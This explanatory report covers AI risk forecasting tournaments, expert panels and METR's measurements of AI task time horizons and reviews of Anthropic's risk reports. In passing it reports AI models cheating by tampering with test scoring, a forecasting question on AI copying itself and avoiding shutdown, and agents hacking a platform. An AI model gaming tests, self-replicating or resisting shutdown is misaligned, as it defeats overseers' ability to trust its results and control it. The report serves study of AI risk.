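Carlsmith and the superforecasters who reviewed his report disagreed about AI risk, and nobody could show whose judgement deserved more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make predictions more accurate, has studied that question more systematically than anyone else. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, runs it with Josh Rosenberg and Philip Tetlock, whose earlier forecasting tournaments identified the first superforecasters. The institute puts the same questions to specialists and superforecasters, has them debate their answers, and has begun to compare those answers with what happened.

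### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Only 32 of the experts specialised in AI, and the rest worked on biological risks, nuclear weapons, climate change or long-run risks in general.

Karger described the study's design to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The organisers spent about six months writing definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered everything from mild annoyance to extinction. Participants forecast the chance that each threat would cause a catastrophe or human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered some of the 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would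 cost by 2024.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then revised their forecasts in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Throughout the tournament, participants explained their forecasts in writing, producing more than five million words. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts, as well as explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, according to the institute's forum series *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

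The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means that at least 10 per cent of the world's population dies within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear weapons cause human extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Natural events, such as an asteroid, cause human extinction | 0.004% | about 0.004% |
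| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| A catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

The expert figure for each threat comes only from specialists in that threat, so the well-known 3 per cent for AI extinction is the median of at most 32 people. Experts and superforecasters agreed almost perfectly about asteroids and other natural events, which rules out the idea that experts simply give higher numbers to everything. Both groups could start from the same craters and other geological records when estimating those risks. No such record exists for AI or nuclear extinction, and the experts' estimates for both were seven or eight times the superforecasters'.

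The two groups were closer on how fast AI would improve. Experts expected an AI system with a long list of advanced abilities by 2046, and superforecasters expected one by 2060. But experts saw a 25 per cent chance that world economic growth would exceed 15 per cent in some year before 2100. Superforecasters, who expected the world to absorb advanced AI gradually, put the chance at 2 or 3 per cent.

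Four months of argument hardly changed either group's views. In the journal version of the results, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions because they would never be proved wrong. They note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The extreme long-run forecasts are weak evidence of bias, since an unbiased person who expected the danger to come from systems not yet built would make the same forecasts. The overestimate of other people's worry is harder to explain without bias.

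Some participants later offered more mundane explanations. They said the two groups were already tired from months of work when they met, and that comment threads are a poor place to change people's minds about complicated subjects.

The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42 per cent had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which supplies much of AI safety's staff and money, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Among the experts, 51 per cent dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters, so the experts who finished were unusually keen on this kind of exercise. The institute warned that the experts do not represent their fields, but people quoting the 3 per cent tend to leave this out.

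Such small estimates may also depend on how the question is asked. In a separate survey, the institute asked some members of the public for the chance of extinction as a percentage and others for the odds, as one in so many. The answers given as odds were about a million times lower. Superforecasters and specialists are more used to probabilities, so the format probably affected them less, but the institute had not tested this. Even a much smaller effect could greatly change the 0.38 per cent estimate.

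CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* goes further and objects to expressing the risk as a single probability. If a die has a star on one face, two blank faces, and three faces that nobody has seen, the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. A forecaster who answers "a third" hides that most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance about the die, not from the roll. CSET thinks most of the uncertainty about AI risk also comes from ignorance, and would rather report both ends of the range. A range would be more honest about what forecasters know, but it would be harder to score, and a government deciding how much to spend would still have to pick a point within it.

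### How to reward a forecast about 2100

Tournaments normally reward forecasters with a *scoring rule*, a formula that compares what they predicted with what happened. A common rule charges a penalty equal to the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the true probability is p and the forecaster reports q, the average penalty is

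p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

This is smallest when q equals p, so the best policy is to report what one really believes.

The rule is nearly useless for forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100. The organisers cannot calculate the penalty for decades, and they never could if extinction happened. Even if they could, the rule would barely reward careful forecasting. Suppose the true probability is 3 per cent and a forecaster reports 0.38 per cent. The extra penalty is (0.03 − 0.0038)², or about 0.0007 on a scale from 0 to 1, and hardly anyone would do an extra week of research to avoid it.

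Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend *reciprocal scoring*. The organisers randomly divide forecasters with good records into two teams and reward each team for predicting the other's median answer. Forecasts can be scored within days, however distant the date in the question. The idea goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who compared investing to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will find prettiest.

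Keynes meant the comparison as a criticism, and the obvious worry is that forecasters will chase one another's opinions and forget about the truth. Karger and colleagues reply that this depends on the rules. If the teams cannot communicate, and each expects the other to study the question carefully, then a forecaster's best guess about the other team's conclusion is the one they reach through their own careful study. Forecasters could also score well by colluding or by all giving the same lazy answer, so the organisers have to make both impractical. They can also test the method by pairing it with ordinary questions that resolve soon. At least over short periods, the people who were good at predicting other forecasters were also good at predicting events.

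Reciprocal scoring has a drawback that better rules cannot remove. A forecaster who has found a sound reason to put some risk at 10 per cent, but expects the other team to miss it and answer 1 per cent, will score best by answering 1 per cent. So the method discourages carelessness, but it also discourages forecasters from giving correct answers that they expect others to miss. Karger and colleagues call it a "silver-standard" measure, to be trusted only where tests against real outcomes have shown that it works. In the tournament, participants made their own long-run forecasts and predicted one another's.

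### Checking the answers in 2025

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The institute reported the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Experts had put the probability of this happening by then at 8.6 per cent, and superforecasters at 2.3 per cent. The experts' median forecast was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035. Language models also beat expectations on three standard tests, which covered school competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts. On average, experts had given the four results a probability of 24.6 per cent, and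 superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

An observer who began by trusting the two groups equally about the pace of AI should move towards the experts. On the olympiad result alone, the observer's confidence in them should rise from 50 per cent to

0.086 / (0.086 + 0.023) ≈ 79 per cent

The three language tests support the same conclusion as the other result, but they add less evidence than three independent results would, because all four depended on the same rapid progress in language models.

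Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, whereas they had underestimated progress in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts had expected faster technical change than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology.

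Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily produce. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant did not beat either a formula that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. These formulas were hard to beat because many of the questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly. The median forecast of the whole group was much more accurate than the typical participant's, but even it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

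The most important finding was that accurate participants were neither more nor less worried about long-run risks than inaccurate ones. The institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlation between accuracy and estimated risk was close to zero for every long-run risk the institute checked.

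The tournament was run partly to look for a link between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. A forecast about 2100 cannot be checked in time to be useful, so an outsider has to judge the forecaster instead, and a good short-run record is the usual reason for listening to superforecasters. If the more accurate forecasters had consistently given lower estimates of AI risk, that would have been a serious argument for the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, while higher estimates would have favoured the experts. Instead, the forecasters' short-run records give an outsider almost no reason to prefer either figure. This also weakens the common argument that AI risk can be dismissed because the people with the best forecasting records are not worried about it.

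A zero correlation does not prove that skill at short-run questions is irrelevant to long-run ones, because thirty-eight questions measure an individual's skill only roughly, and noisy measurement can hide a real correlation. Most of the questions also had little to do with how a catastrophe would come about. The next large batch resolves in 2030. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9 per cent chance and superforecasters 1 per cent.

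### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers thought the 2022 groups had failed to agree because they never properly engaged. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants, perhaps including some of the AI experts, had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before. In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller, more intensive *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to pinpoint where they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in March 2024, reports the results from 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants.

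Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Both groups forecast the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The definition was narrower than usual and covered only human extinction or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that kept most people alive would not count, although it would satisfy Carlsmith's premises.

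The preparation was aimed mainly at the sceptics. They read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky arguing that AI could make this century the most important in history, and other material on AI risk that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The concerned participants encountered the sceptics' arguments on a shared forum and in video calls. Every two weeks each participant had a one-to-one call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's views. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

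The two groups' estimates hardly moved, with the sceptics' median going from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent and the concerned group's from 25 to 20 per cent. Even these changes overstate the effect of the discussion, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4 that spring. The sceptics' initial estimates ranged from one in a billion to 3 per cent.

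Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. The first was that the two sides had misunderstood each other. They found moderate evidence against this, since participants could summarise their opponents' arguments well. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris he saw no sign that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement where 50 to 100 had not.

A second possibility was that the sides expected different things in the next few years. If so, events by 2030 would settle the matter. To test this the participants searched for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds. A good crux has to be reasonably likely to come out either way as well as important if it does. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk at 25 per cent and finds a question with a 20 per cent chance of a yes. A yes would lower this person's estimate to 6.2 per cent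 and a no would raise it to 29.7. The two possibilities average out to the original figure, as they must:

0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 ≈ 25

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 candidate questions. One of the best was whether METR or a similar testing group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The effect is small because the sceptics gave a yes only about a 1 per cent chance. A yes would raise their risk estimate from 0.1 to 1 per cent, still far below the concerned group's. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which showed some of the behaviour the question is about but did not establish that a system can survive and spread on its own.

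The disagreement came mostly from different expectations about timing. Both sides thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100, with medians of 90 per cent for the sceptics and 88 per cent for the concerned. They also gave similar chances, 30 and 40 per cent respectively, to at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. These outcomes included the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being, so the sceptics' 30 per cent was not an estimate of extinction risk alone. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics still thought the danger was real, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

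The sides also differed in ways that had little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humans are hard to wipe out, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. The concerned group was also willing to follow an argument through many steps, whereas the sceptics thought such arguments had a bad record and wanted demonstrations. One of the most informative cruxes for each side was whether its own members would change their minds by 2030. This means that members of each group are partly waiting for one another, which may be sensible, since a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests there is new evidence.

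Open Philanthropy funded the project, and its staff suggested the first candidates for the concerned group and the reading material for the sceptics. Members of Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs pledge part of their wealth to good causes, funded the work on reciprocal scoring. The institute therefore depends in part on the largest funder of the field whose claims it tests. However, the sceptics remained unpersuaded after eight weeks, contrary to what that funder may have hoped.

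### The monthly expert panel

The 2022 experts were few, and many came from one community. In June 2025 the institute began surveying a much larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and it plans to continue until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports 339 experts. *Introducing LEAP* lists them as 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, some of them from AI safety organisations such as GovAI. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

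On this panel, the old division between superforecasters and experts has mostly disappeared. The two groups give similar answers to most questions, and an expert's profession is a poor predictor of their forecasts. Individual experts still disagree widely. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a quarter of them gave AI at least an even chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2030, while another quarter put the chance at 10 per cent or less. Some of the doubters argued that the current kind of AI could not produce the deep new ideas needed. Others noted that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, so they may have been forecasting the award rather than the proof.

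The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of its ninth survey, which covered severe harms and ran in May and June 2026. The median superforecaster gave a 70 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert put it at 62 per cent and the median member of the public at 35 per cent.

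The survey also asked about a catastrophe of the size used in the tournament, in which more than 10 per cent of the world's population dies within five years. Panel members answered separately for a slow and a rapid scenario. AI in 2030 is a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
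|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are the median expert's figures. In the rapid world, the same panel put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15 per cent by 2100, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI.

The figures for 2100 are very close to those from 2022, when superforecasters gave 2.13 per cent and AI experts 12 per cent without being told how fast AI would progress. Perhaps the two groups were picturing different speeds in 2022. The match could also be a coincidence, because the panels have different members and because forecasts of AI's near-term abilities were not strong cruxes in the adversarial collaboration. But few of the questions in that collaboration described anything as extreme as AI overtaking the best people at nearly everything by 2030.

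### A question about votes

Calculating a single overall figure from the risk table requires the probability of each world. In the panel's first survey, experts estimated what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. The institute initially reported their answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves, with the average expert giving rapid progress by 2030 a 23 per cent chance and slow progress 28 per cent. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out the discrepancy in November 2025.

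Two experts can give the same answer to that question and hold very different views. Suppose one thinks the outcome in 2030 will be clear, with a 23 per cent chance that everybody on the panel votes for "rapid" and a 77 per cent chance that nobody does. This expert answers 23 per cent because that is the average share of the vote. Another is certain that the outcome will be ambiguous, with 23 per cent of the panel voting for "rapid" and most people choosing something milder. This expert also answers 23 per cent, but gives rapid progress almost no chance of being the panel's verdict. The critic compared this to an election, where predicting that a candidate will get 55 per cent of the vote is different from giving the candidate a 55 per cent chance of winning.

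The institute immediately agreed that it should have included the words "closest match". It defended its use of probabilities for longer, arguing that asking about other people's judgements is an established way to reward forecasts on questions with no objective answer, which is the reasoning behind reciprocal scoring. After a second forum writer, titotal, took up the argument, the institute corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23 per cent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. Afterwards, titotal explained the error in full in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

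The correction changed no data, but it removed one of the study's most quotable numbers. Two unpaid readers caught a mistake that the paper's 23 authors had missed, and persuaded the institute to fix it. Later questions have been better. In April and May 2026, the panel estimated the probability that more than half its members would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. That wording does produce a probability. The median expert's answer was 80 per cent, and the middle estimate of when this would happen was 2050.

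### The panel's forecasts against events

The same survey, the panel's eighth, asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The best result when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This already exceeded the public's forecast, and more than four-fifths of the rise that experts had expected over eight months had happened in under three weeks. Experts expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks in 2030, and superforecasters expected this in 2028. Reaching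 eight hours from 3.1 takes only about 1.4 doublings.

Events have also caught up, wholly or partly, with two of the panel's other forecasts.

| Question | Median expert's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33%, soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| The US, UK or EU restricts the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds | 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 | In June 2026 the US suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, after their release |

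The programming result is less dramatic than it looks, because a score of 33 per cent meant solving 5 of 15 problems. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* noted that earlier models had collectively solved three of them already.

The American order does not count as a yes, because the question was about a model's first release. But someone interested in whether governments would step in might think the panel's forecast had partly come true.

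AI progressed faster than the panel expected on both measures of its abilities, as it did after the 2022 tournament. The panel's estimates of the risk of catastrophe are five times higher in the rapid world than in the slow one, so if its members have been underestimating the speed of AI, they have probably been giving too little weight to the world they consider more dangerous. They could still be overestimating or underestimating how dangerous that world is, and nothing that has happened so far tests that part of the forecast.

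## METR's measurements of AI abilities and its reviews of company risk reports

METR, short for Model Evaluation & Threat Research, produced the test result that overtook the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in May 2026. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI systems can do without human help and reviews AI companies' risk reports. It began as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded, and became a separate organisation in December 2023.

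METR is funded by donations, including about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists who fund large projects together. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, and it also gives technical help to the European AI Office. METR does not charge the companies it evaluates, but they give it free use of their models, which it needs for its evaluations, research and engineering. It therefore depends on their cooperation, and a company that disliked one review could refuse the next.

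### Measuring ability in hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the *task time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR wanted a unit that people could interpret, because most AI tests produce a percentage, and it is hard to know what a score of 70 per cent means for anybody's work.

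METR begins its measurements by paying skilled contractors, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. If it has no reliable times for a task, it uses experts' estimates.

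Next, an AI system attempts the same tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six attempts at each task, or roughly 1,000 attempts per model. A program scores most results. Staff then look for attempts where the model cheated, for example by tampering with the scoring, and correct those scores by hand.

Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched letter S, to the success rates:

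P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (log₂ H − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, H is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length. When t equals H, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half.

Suppose a model has a 50 per cent horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6. An 80 per cent chance means odds of four to one, so the exponent has to reach the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by the slope gives 1.39 / 0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings. The 80 per cent horizon is therefore 2.3 doublings shorter than an hour:

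60 / 2^2.3 ≈ 12 minutes

The same model would succeed at a four-hour task about 23 per cent of the time. A "one-hour" model is therefore fairly dependable only on tasks of 15 minutes or less.

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though people often take it for the time an AI system can work unattended. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. The 50 per cent success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success varies from one task to another. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

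### The trend and where the measurements run out

The original paper found that the 50 per cent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's o3 was among the leading models at the time, with a horizon of about 110 minutes. There were already signs that the horizon was doubling faster in 2024, perhaps every four months.

The faster pace has continued. METR measured a 50 per cent time horizon of just under 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The horizon had doubled 2.7 times in the ten months since o3, or once every 3.7 months, though the comparison is a little rough because METR enlarged its set of tasks in between. The choice of success rate makes a surprising difference to measured progress over short periods. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 55 minutes. The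 50 per cent horizon of Opus 4.6 was 82 per cent longer, but its 80 per cent horizon, at 70 minutes, was only 27 per cent longer.

When METR published the Mythos result in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The original tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours, so a curve fitted to them provides very little information about longer tasks.

METR has since written longer tasks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports the results and also includes open-ended tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability. METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical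 arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, but it is still unclear how far the resulting skill carries over to work that is harder to check.

### How far to trust the numbers

METR releases its analysis code and data, so outsiders have been able to take the measurement apart.

The human times are an obvious weak point. METR treats each one as exact, although it may come from only a few attempts, and drops the attempts that failed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, since people who gave up would presumably have needed longer than those who finished. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would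 move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, the trend line moves up or down but its slope doesn't change.

This would fail if the error grew with the length of the task. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, in which case the recorded times understate how hard the long tasks are. ErnestScribbler could not test whether this happened and has asked METR for the data.

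METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), William Fithian dropped this assumption and re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that among tasks taking humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models whose horizons were in the 2-to-30-minute range a few years ago would have seemed to be improving faster than they really were. The 50 per cent horizons of recent models are far longer, and at those lengths Fithian found METR's assumption close to correct.

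In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks and revised its estimates for 14 of its 33 models. It found that the new values mostly fell within the old margins of error.

Critics also objected that nearly all the tasks involved software or research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) responded by using other people's tests of skills such as self-driving and operating a computer. It found similar exponential trends, though the time horizons themselves differed greatly in length. METR expects horizons across all paid work to vary by several orders of magnitude, so a claim like "AI can now do 12-hour tasks" means little unless it specifies the kind of task.

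The hardest objection to answer is that the tasks are too tidy. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite test of success. The contractors whose times were used as the human baseline had as little background knowledge as a new hire, while people in ordinary jobs know the project, their colleagues and the unwritten rules. METR accepts this objection, and found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged all of the work instead of running an automatic test.

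Evidence from workplaces fits that. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and no model met the group's standard for an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared projected time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on how their staff use AI. At 80 per cent success, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The projections were converted from a general ability score, not measured directly by METR, so the conversion may explain part of the gap. But even a much smaller gap would be a good reason not to read the horizon as a forecast of what AI will do in an office.

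### The programmers who slowed down

METR had found the same gap in a randomised trial in 2025. It recruited 16 experienced programmers who had known the large open-source projects they worked on for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and METR randomly decided for each job whether they could use AI.

The jobs took the programmers 19 per cent longer with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent, and economists and machine-learning experts had predicted even larger savings. Afterwards the programmers still believed that AI had saved them 20 per cent.

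The trial was small and tested early-2025 tools on people who had little to gain from help because they knew their own code so well. The finding that has lasted best is that skilled people can be wrong about whether a tool speeds them up at all. Companies often rely on asking their staff whether a tool helps.

In contrast to the earlier finding, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes new evidence that more recent models make programmers faster. By then the trial had become hard to run, because some programmers found AI so useful that they refused to take part if they might have to work without it, or withheld the tasks for which they most wanted it. Without those programmers and tasks, the trial will underestimate the benefit.

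METR then ran a survey that separated gains in speed from gains in value (METR, 2026). For example, someone might use AI to produce ten charts in the time one used to take. If nine were hardly worth making, the work is ten times faster but not much more valuable.

In November METR piloted a design that avoids the refusal problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot tested only one task, and because everyone had AI, it cannot show how much faster people work with either model than without AI.

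### What companies publish about their own models

How much AI speeds up research matters most inside the companies that build AI. If each model helps them build the next one sooner, AI abilities could advance faster than the precautions. Outsiders cannot run trials at these companies without permission, so for years they depended on what the companies chose to release.

Company safety teams mainly publish two kinds of document. A *system card* comes out with a new model and describes how the company tested it. A *risk report* covers all of a company's models over some period and argues for a conclusion about how dangerous they are. Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026 and its second, which is 186 pages long, in August.

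The February report concluded that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic let METR see some of the private evidence, including results from an internal staff survey. METR (2026) published its review in May and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." The survey was small and its questions were crude. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", a mistake that readers of the public report would have found very hard to spot. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it.

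METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. By May there was other evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, including METR's own tests. A reviewer checking only Anthropic's conclusion would have passed the report, but METR also checked the reasoning. This matters more for later reports, because a flawed argument that led to the right conclusion about a weak model may not do so for a stronger one.

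The August report was franker. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that one of its safety filters had a gap that nobody at the company noticed for eleven months, and that its best tests of research ability were no longer informative because the models did too well on them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he had been sceptical of such reports but changed his mind because the company was revealing alarming things it had no obligation to reveal.

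Anthropic was less forthcoming about the speed of its own research. Claude now wrote a "large majority" of the code going into the company's products, as Benzinga reported in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), and AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason.

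METR read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also that the overall figure was plausibly above two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than Anthropic's "less than two", which was true but which a reader could reasonably have taken to mean 1.3.

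In this sense, the August report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold, which it thought those models had plausibly already crossed.

Outsiders had been able to use public figures to roughly estimate how much AI speeds up work at an AI company. Anthropic had disclosed that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher there could get done. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed, and the inference holds only if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which outsiders cannot check.

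### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR reviewed the August report as part of a larger investigation. It had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and they interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for this except free use of models, which it used mostly to analyse data.

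Anthropic showed METR its measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power it used for each, and the test scores of unreleased models. METR also saw the company's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. This is far more than an evaluator normally gets. When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and METR's confidence in the results depended partly on those answers.

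On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Most of the public evidence for this is one graph, which uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many tests into a single score so that progress remains visible after models master the easier ones. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

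That estimate depends on the method. METR got results from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable choices, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It said the lower figure might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to such tests than its rivals' models are.

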